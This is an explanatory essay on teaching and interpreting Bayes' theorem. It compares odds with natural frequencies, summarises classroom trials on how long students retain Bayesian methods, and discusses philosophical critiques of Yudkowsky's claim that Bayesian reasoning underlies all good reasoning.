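The mammography problem works just as well with odds. Multiplying 1:99 by 25:3 gives 25:297, and 25 out of 322 is 7.8%. The strip problem has simpler numbers, which probably makes it better for learning the method, but its answer is less surprising. Someone who ignores the base rate and answers 90% is off by a factor of about two, compared with a factor of ten for the mammogram. The mammography problem is memorable largely because its answer is so surprising.

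### Are odds easier?

Whether natural frequencies or odds work better depends on the number of tests, according to a trial by Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*. They gave 329 medical and psychology students the mammography numbers, relabelled as a test for a virus, once as natural frequencies and once as odds, without any teaching. In the odds version, students read that the odds of infection were 10 to 990 and that a positive result made them eight times higher, so the answer was 80 to 990.

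With one positive test, 36.2% of students were right using natural frequencies and 21.6% using odds. With two positive tests in a row, few students were right with either format, but odds did better, at 10.6% compared with 4.9% for natural frequencies. With odds, the second step is simple because the odds are just multiplied by eight again, giving 640 to 990. Someone using natural frequencies first has to turn the test's counts back into rates.

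About a third of the wrong answers to the single-test odds problem had the right first number and the wrong second one, such as 80 to 920. These students may have assumed that the two numbers still had to add up to 1,000. Readers of the guide could make a similar mistake, since 3:4 is easy to misread as three quarters. Schulz and colleagues also note that in earlier studies where people had to convert the odds to a probability, as the guide's readers do in the last step, success rates were sometimes only about 10%.

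The trial shows that short arithmetic doesn't make odds easy for beginners. It can't show that the guide teaches badly, though, because the students had no instruction, and the guide has two pages of pictures before odds come up.

### What happened to Arbital

The team behind Arbital stopped developing it in 2017. In February 2025 the staff of LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, moved Arbital's public pages to the forum. The guide is also on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the same material. There, all four answers to the opening question and their page lists appear one after another, mixed with scraps of code, so readers have to choose a list and follow it themselves. That copy still has the explanations, but it has lost the tailoring that was one of the guide's main advantages over the essay.

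### Do people remember what they learn?

Early in the essay, Yudkowsky writes that people find Bayesian reasoning very hard to learn and "rapidly forget Bayesian methods once the tutoring is over". He says this is as true of trained professionals as of beginners. Psychologists have tested the claim with short courses that use much the same tools as the essay and the guide, although none of the trials described here used either text.

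The best-known trial, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), came out two years before the essay. It taught some people to put probabilities into the formula and others to turn them into natural frequencies with a grid or a tree diagram. According to Fenwick and colleagues' summary, hardly anyone could solve the problems before the course, and straight after it accuracy was about 60% in the formula group and 75% to 90% in the frequency groups. Five weeks later the formula group had dropped to around 20%, while the frequency groups were still doing well. So Yudkowsky's remark was right about the formula, but there was already evidence that people could remember the method he was about to teach.

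Two other studies found the same pattern. Ruscio (2003), in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, taught 113 students a mammogram problem with the formula, a two-by-two table, a frequency grid or a frequency tree. All four groups did equally well on new problems at first, but the formula group solved fewer four weeks later. Kurzenhäuser (2005), in the dissertation *Natural frequencies in medical risk communication*, compared two versions of a one-hour class for medical students. Those who had learned to use natural frequencies did better two months later.

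More recent trials make the frequency method look less durable. Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025), in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, randomly assigned 515 law and medical students to one of four computer courses or to no course. The courses took about half an hour. All the test problems gave percentages and no diagram, as real medical information usually does, and an answer had to be within half a percentage point. These are the success rates their statistical model gives for a student with average school mathematics grades:

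| Course | Before | Right after | About 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree with natural frequencies | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Probability tree, as taught in schools | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Natural frequencies without a diagram | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square with natural frequencies | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

The double tree splits the whole group into sick and healthy and then by test result, as an ordinary tree does. It also rejoins the branches underneath, so that one box shows the total number who tested positive, which people tend to forget to add up. Students who learned the double tree kept about three quarters of what they had gained. Those who learned natural frequencies without a diagram lost more than half, and after eight weeks they were only nine points ahead of people who had taken no course.

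The unit square, a square cut into four rectangles whose areas match the sizes of the four groups, did badly, although earlier research had suggested that it helps as much as the double tree. In the tests, students had to draw the diagram themselves. Right after the course 58% drew the unit square, and eight weeks later only 22% did, compared with 79% and 50% for the double tree. Steib and colleagues point out that a very small base rate is impossible to draw to scale. The essay's bars and the guide's waterfalls may have the same weakness. They are good to look at, but a reader who meets a new problem a month later has to draw them from memory, and with a base rate of 1% one of the two parts is barely visible.

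A trial in South Korea found even less difference between methods. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students’ estimation*, showed 231 medical students a 15-minute video on either frequency trees or the formula. Both groups scored about 87% afterwards. A month later the tree group scored 72% and the formula group 68%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The students had averaged 69% before watching the videos, so little of the improvement seems to have lasted. The comparison is rough, because the questions changed from test to test and about a quarter of the students skipped the last one. The starting score was high partly because the questions were multiple choice with four options.

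Among students who had never had a class on test accuracy, however, the tree group was ahead after a month, by 75% to 59%. This comparison wasn't part of the original plan, so it needs repeating. If further studies find the same result, it supports Yudkowsky's decision to leave the formula until late, at least for beginners.

Short courses clearly help students answer more questions correctly on the day of the class. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023, *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*) gave 577 medical students in Berlin a one-hour class on frequency trees. One test question was about a forest where 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous and any other mushroom a 5% chance, and students had to find the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red. (In odds form, the prior odds of 1:4 times the likelihood ratio of 4:1 gives 4:4, or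 50%.) The share of correct answers rose from 36% to 64%. On a second question, which gave natural frequencies, it rose from 68% to 89%.

The study had no untrained comparison group, and the students answered the same two questions before and after the class, so practice may explain some of the gain. The researchers didn't test them again later. Still, after an hour of teaching, the students did no better on the percentage question than they had on the natural-frequency question before the class. A hospital that printed its test information as counts might therefore achieve as much as one that trained its staff, though the two questions weren't equally difficult.

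Practice alone can make people much better at screening problems. Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, gave 256 British adults a series of these problems in natural frequencies. Some people only worked through them. Others were also told whether each answer was right, and were given either highlighted text or a 32-second animation showing how the groups divide. No one was taught Bayes' rule. Among those who only practised on questions about positive results, accuracy rose from 35% to 60% and was still 59% eight to ten days later. The feedback, highlighting and animation brought no consistent extra benefit.

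The test problems had the same numbers each time, so people may have become familiar with them rather than learned something general. But they did about as well when the researchers switched the question from positive results to negative ones or the reverse. This is mildly encouraging for Yudkowsky's essay, which is mostly exercises, and less so for its applets.

Practice also helped people retain the formula in Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's experiments. When they offered formula-trained people a reward for doing well on the later test, accuracy stayed at about 70% instead of falling to 20%. In interviews, some of them said they had reviewed the method before the test.

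## Is Bayes' theorem the standard for all good reasoning?

In the last third of "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem", Yudkowsky argues that the theorem governs all reasoning from evidence and that scientific method is a special case of it. These claims go far beyond the arithmetic, which is all a doctor needs to interpret a mammogram result correctly.

Yudkowsky begins with an online chat room conversation in which he asked whether people expected a nuclear war in the next 20 years. One man said no, but predicted that biological warfare would wipe out 99.4% of humanity within ten years. When Yudkowsky asked why not 100%, the man said he was an optimist. But the man would be just as optimistic if such a war were going to kill everyone, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his optimism shouldn't change the estimate. If he argued that optimists work harder and so help a little to prevent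 disaster, Yudkowsky would let him change it very slightly.

On this view, the theorem also determines how far a belief should move. A woman who puts her prior probability of cancer at 1% should raise it to 7.8% after a positive mammogram, "no more, no less", whatever her temperament. Yudkowsky compares this to thermodynamics, which limits how much work anyone can get from a difference in temperature. He thinks Bayesian reasoning similarly gets the most out of a piece of evidence, and that other methods are good to the extent that they come close to it.

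### The theorem and the philosophy

People dispute Bayesianism, a view of what ideal reasoning is, but not the theorem itself, which follows in a few lines from the definition of conditional probability. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo breaks this view into five claims about ideal reasoners: they think in statements that are either true or false; they give each statement a probability; that probability represents their personal degree of belief; at any moment, their probabilities obey the laws of probability; and they change these probabilities only when new evidence arrives, using Bayes' theorem.

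You can accept the theorem and reject any of these. Frequentists, for example, define probability as how often something happens in the long run. They can use the theorem for mammograms without accepting that a probability is a personal degree of belief.

In the sequel, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky writes that the theorems are certain but that people can disagree about when they apply, and he admits that his own views aren't the consensus among Bayesians. He also says that the first essay tries to avoid controversy. The egg and mammogram problems do avoid it, but the passage about science hardly does.

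### Does Popper's philosophy follow from the theorem?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that observations can refute a scientific theory but never confirm one. Yudkowsky thinks Popper was half right, because Bayes' theorem shows that observations can do both, but that refuting evidence is much stronger than confirming evidence.

Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.0001% if a theory is true and 1% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1:10,000, or −40 decibels, so someone who was 99% sure of the theory would have to drop to about 1%. A successful prediction usually can't provide equally strong evidence for a theory, because the theory can't give an observation a probability above 100%. If the observation would have a 50% chance even if the theory were false, the ratio is at most 2:1. Newton's theory of gravity had centuries of successful predictions, but Einstein's general relativity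 made nearly all the same ones, so those successes didn't favour Newton's theory over Einstein's.

Yudkowsky's figures are right, but his conclusion that falsification is much stronger than confirmation doesn't hold in general. An observation that counts 10,000 to 1 against a theory counts just as strongly for its negation, so every strong refutation is also a strong confirmation. It doesn't feel like one because "Newton was wrong" covers many unspecified rival theories, and scientists want to confirm a precise theory.

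Swapping the two figures reverses the asymmetry. If a theory gives a 1% chance to a reading that would otherwise have a 0.0001% chance, observing that reading favors the theory by 10,000 to 1. This can happen when a theory predicts a quantity to several decimal places and measurements match the prediction. It also fits Yudkowsky's rule that evidence is strong when it would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were false.

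He objects that we can never know how likely an observation would be if a theory were false, because we can't go through all the possible alternatives. But his refutation also depends on that probability, unless the theory makes the observation strictly impossible. The 1% in his example covers every rival theory, including those nobody has thought of.

Yudkowsky also uses his "Law of Conservation of Probability" to derive Popper's demand that theories be falsifiable. Under this law, the two possible results of a test can't both support a theory, which rules out theories whose supporters treat every outcome as a success. But this requirement is weaker than Popper's. If a theory gives a result a 51% chance and its only rival gives it 50%, the theory meets the Bayesian requirement even though the opposite result would barely lower its probability.

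The theorem supports some of Popper's advice and contradicts the rest, so calling his philosophy a "special case" of it overstates how far the two agree. Popper thought there was no such thing as confirmation, and Yudkowsky calls this a mistake.

### Where do the numbers come from?

The mammography problem gives a base rate, a hit rate and a false-positive rate. The man in the chat room had no comparable figures for biological war, because there is no population of worlds in which to count how often one happens.

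Yudkowsky's best answer is in the sequel, where he treats a probability as something other people can score. If you call a hundred unrelated things "98% certain", you should be wrong about twice. Mr Spock of *Star Trek* does badly on this test because he gives the ship a 2.837% chance of survival, but it survives nine times out of ten.

Yudkowsky's scoring rule takes the logarithm of the probability you gave to whatever happened. Your expected score is highest when you report exactly what you believe. The total is also the same however you group the questions. If you give 60% to one event and then 25% to the next, and both happen, you score the same as someone who gave 15% to both happening. So you can test a person's probabilities for one-off events by scoring many of them together.

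But a score only shows afterwards that the probabilities were bad, and Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee good ones. In *Radical Probabilism*, Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, points out that Bayesian updating doesn't by itself teach people to be calibrated, which means being right 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. Scoring also requires known outcomes, so nobody can build up a track record of predicting human extinction.

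Likelihood ratios can sometimes help when there is no population to count. Demski imagines an artefact that ancient aliens might have made. A metallurgist's tests favour an earthly origin by 4:1, and an anthropologist thinks the style favours aliens by 2:1. If these judgments are independent and you started at 3:1 for an earthly origin, you multiply 3:1 by 4:1 and 1:2 to get 6:1 for an earthly origin. You don't have to understand the tests, but somebody has to judge the ratios and the starting odds.

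### Theories nobody has thought of

A harder problem is that the probability of the evidence if a theory is false depends on all the theory's rivals. Suppose A and B are the only theories anyone has proposed, each with a prior of 50%. The evidence has a 10% chance if A is true and a 1% chance if B is true. Then someone proposes theory C, under which the evidence has a 90% chance, and everyone agrees that C should have had a prior of 10%.

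| Theory | Chance it gives the evidence | Prior without C | Posterior without C | Prior with C | Posterior with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 91% | 45% | 32% |
| B | 1% | 50% | 9% | 45% | 3% |
| C | 90% | – | – | 10% | 65% |

Lengthening the list of theories lowers the probability of theory A from 91% to 32%, although nobody has observed anything new. Bayes' theorem gives the right answer for each list, but it can't be used to discover that the first list was too short.

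One possible fix is to reserve some probability for "none of the above" from the start. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that this is more than a small technical adjustment. You would need to know how likely the evidence is under theories nobody has described, and that likelihood can greatly change the result. In the example, suppose the unknown theories have a 10% prior. If the evidence has a 90% chance under them, A ends at 32%. If it has a 0.1% chance, A ends at 91%.

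A is still ten times as probable as B, whatever C turns out to be, because the odds between them depend only on their own priors and predictions. You can therefore use the theorem to compare the theories you have, even when you can't calculate how probable any of them is overall.

More data won't necessarily help if none of the hypotheses you're considering is true. Demski shows this with a coin, and Yudkowsky's poker chips work the same way. Suppose you are sure that your bag is either 70% red or 70% blue, but it's really half red and half blue. Reds and blues keep cancelling out, so the odds never settle. Whenever you have drawn four more reds than blues, you'll be 97% sure that the bag is 70% red, which is false.

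### Checking a model without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi use Bayesian methods but object to the philosophy that usually comes with them. They say that every model in social science is false. Updating shifts probability among the models being considered, so it can't show that all of them are bad. To find that out, statisticians fit a model, use it to simulate new data, and check whether the real data look similar.

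In one project, Gelman and his colleagues studied how income affects voting in the American states. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican overall, but assumed that richer people lean Republican by the same amount in every state. When they plotted the model against survey data, it didn't fit. They then let the effect of income vary between states, and found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states like Mississippi than in rich ones like Connecticut. They fitted the models with Bayesian methods, but they never calculated the probability that any model was true.

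Gelman and Shalizi think scientists in general can tell that a theory is wrong before they have another to replace it. By the start of the twentieth century, for example, physicists could tell that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, though they didn't yet have relativity or quantum mechanics. To calculate a refutation Yudkowsky's way, by contrast, you always need a probability for the evidence if the theory is false.

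The standard Bayesian reply, which Gelman and Shalizi quote from a textbook, is that anyone willing to consider other models should add them to the list. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody could list all the models that might be right. A Bayesian might also say that a statistician who dislikes a graph already suspects some other model would fit better, and so is making a rough comparison. That may be true, but it only describes the statistician's reasoning after the fact. The graph of voters showed what was wrong with the model, and the theorem could help only once somebody had written down a better one.

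Their approach also explains where priors come from more usefully than Yudkowsky's joke does. They treat a prior as one of the model's assumptions, so it doesn't have to express anyone's real beliefs. You state it openly and test it along with the other assumptions by checking what the whole model predicts.

Yudkowsky wrote that a Bayesian revolution was "dethroning" Popper, but Gelman, a leading Bayesian statistician, learned from Popper. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a set of comments on a book by a philosopher of statistics, describes Gelman's method as building Bayesian models and then trying to falsify them.

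None of this affects the mammography problem. A woman either has breast cancer or doesn't, so the list of hypotheses is complete.

### Old evidence and new thoughts

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a different problem in 1980, in a chapter also called *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*. Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers had known this for half a century when Einstein found that general relativity predicts it, and physicists count the result as strong evidence for relativity. But if you are already certain of a fact, you give it a probability of 100% whether the theory is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so by Bayes' theorem old evidence can't support a new theory.

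One reply is that a doctor who has read a mammogram is also certain of the result, but still uses the 80% and 9.6% probabilities that applied before it was known. Doing the same for Mercury would mean asking how likely its motion would seem to someone who hadn't heard of it. That is awkward because nobody ever knew about relativity without knowing about the orbit, but it doesn't look impossible.

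Opinions differ on how serious the problem is. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, attributes it to "an elementary error" by Glymour. The blog post *The Problem of Old Evidence* quotes the philosophers Sprenger and Hartmann, who count it among the "most troubling and persistent" challenges to the Bayesian account of evidence.

Another reply is that Einstein did learn something new, namely that his theory implied Mercury's motion. This is surely right, but strict Bayesianism can't account for it. Real people often learn things by doing calculations, but an ideal Bayesian never could, because the laws of probability require a reasoner to see every logical consequence of a belief at once.

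Logical induction, a theory Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, drops this requirement. As Ngo explains, its probabilities obey the laws of probability in the limit but are not guaranteed to be consistent after a limited time.

Demski reaches similar conclusions from the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who called his view radical probabilism. On this view, your beliefs must be consistent at any one moment, but you may change them just by thinking longer. The usual objection is that if you don't update by Bayes' theorem, a bookmaker can offer you a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees you a loss. Demski answers that the bookmaker has to know in advance how you will change your mind. So the argument applies only to people who can predict their own updates, and nobody can predict the result of a calculation they haven't done.

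Your beliefs must still settle eventually and obey Yudkowsky's conservation law. Jeffrey also had a rule for uncertain evidence. Suppose a smudged report leaves you only 80% sure that a woman's mammogram was positive. You add 80% of the posterior for a positive result to 20% of the posterior for a negative one, which gives about a 6.3% chance of cancer, instead of the 7.8% for a definite positive.

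This repairs the theory but does not yet help much with making decisions. Demski admits to having no new practical tools for reasoning.

Philosophers are still revising the rule for updating. Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that it can fail when you learn both that something is true and how it came to be true. For instance, if you find out that a mammogram was positive because of a harmless cyst, the probability of cancer is no longer 7.8%. A traditional Bayesian could treat the cyst as a second piece of evidence, so this example alone doesn't show that the rule fails.

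### True, false or roughly right

Ngo rejects the first of the five claims, that ideal reasoners deal in statements that are simply true or false. If you say there's a shop 500 metres away, that is probably roughly true but not exactly true. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, yet it seems to imply that there are no mountains. Ngo would rather judge whole models by how close they come to the truth, though he can't say how to measure this.

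John Wentworth replied that degrees of truth don't help. In the shop example, you want to know the size of the error in metres. He agreed that people should think in large models, but said that a Bayesian can do this too, by making each statement's meaning depend on the model it belongs to. His reply handles the shop example well, but is weaker on Ngo's other point, that most scientific work consists of building models, which Bayesianism barely covers. Wentworth largely concedes this, and argues only that Bayesianism doesn't hinder model-building.

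An earlier post, *Against strong bayesianism*, makes clear that Ngo objects to Bayesianism as an ideal of rationality, not to its statistical methods. He thinks it works where people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true. Yudkowsky claims that science is a special case of Bayesian reasoning. In Ngo's view, Bayesian reasoning is itself a special case of a wider theory that nobody has yet written down. According to PulseAugur's *Formal scientific epistemology proposed, contrasting with Bayesian methods*, Ngo has since proposed logical induction as a step towards that theory.

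### Does anyone reason this way?

David Chapman, who writes the online book Meaningness, criticizes what he calls "pop Bayesianism". He says the formula is almost never useful in everyday life, and that its admirers mostly use it to mean that you shouldn't be too sure of your beliefs, which is common sense. He worries that the mathematics makes people more confident instead of less, though his only evidence for this is his impression of Bayesians he has met. He would rather teach probability as "balls into boxes", which is close to Yudkowsky's use of eggs in a barrel.

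The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered in *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"* that this common sense isn't so common. When he was a medical student discussing whether to commit a man who had made vaguely suicidal remarks, another student said they had to if there was any chance of suicide. Alexander replied that there is some chance for everybody, and the student laughed. He compared probability theory to grammar, which people don't need for chatting in their own language but do need for learning a foreign one.

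Chapman replied that he thought Bayesianism was "extremely limited" as an account of good thinking, but not wrong. If Bayesianism means using the formula, people hardly ever do it. If it means paying attention to evidence, nearly everyone already agrees with it, and the theorem has little to do with it. Alexander's story shows that some people need the lesson about uncertainty, but not that they need the theorem, since the other student's mistake was to ignore how small a chance can be.

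Forecasting tournaments are a better test than anecdotes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran large ones on world events, and he and the journalist Dan Gardner describe the most accurate participants in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. Most were ordinary volunteers, not professional forecasters. Many of them know Bayes' theorem but rarely calculate with it. They revise their forecasts often, usually in small steps that match the strength of the new evidence. How much this proves is disputed. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of a long exchange about Popper's philosophy, lists among its themes whether superforecasters show that personal probabilities can track objective ones.

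The superforecasters' results support Yudkowsky on one-off questions, because they assign probabilities to events that will never repeat, and those probabilities turn out to be accurate. The results also support his view that beliefs should change in proportion to the evidence. On the formula itself, they support Chapman. They can't settle the argument with Ngo, because tournament questions list the possible answers and forecasters don't have to invent a theory to take part.
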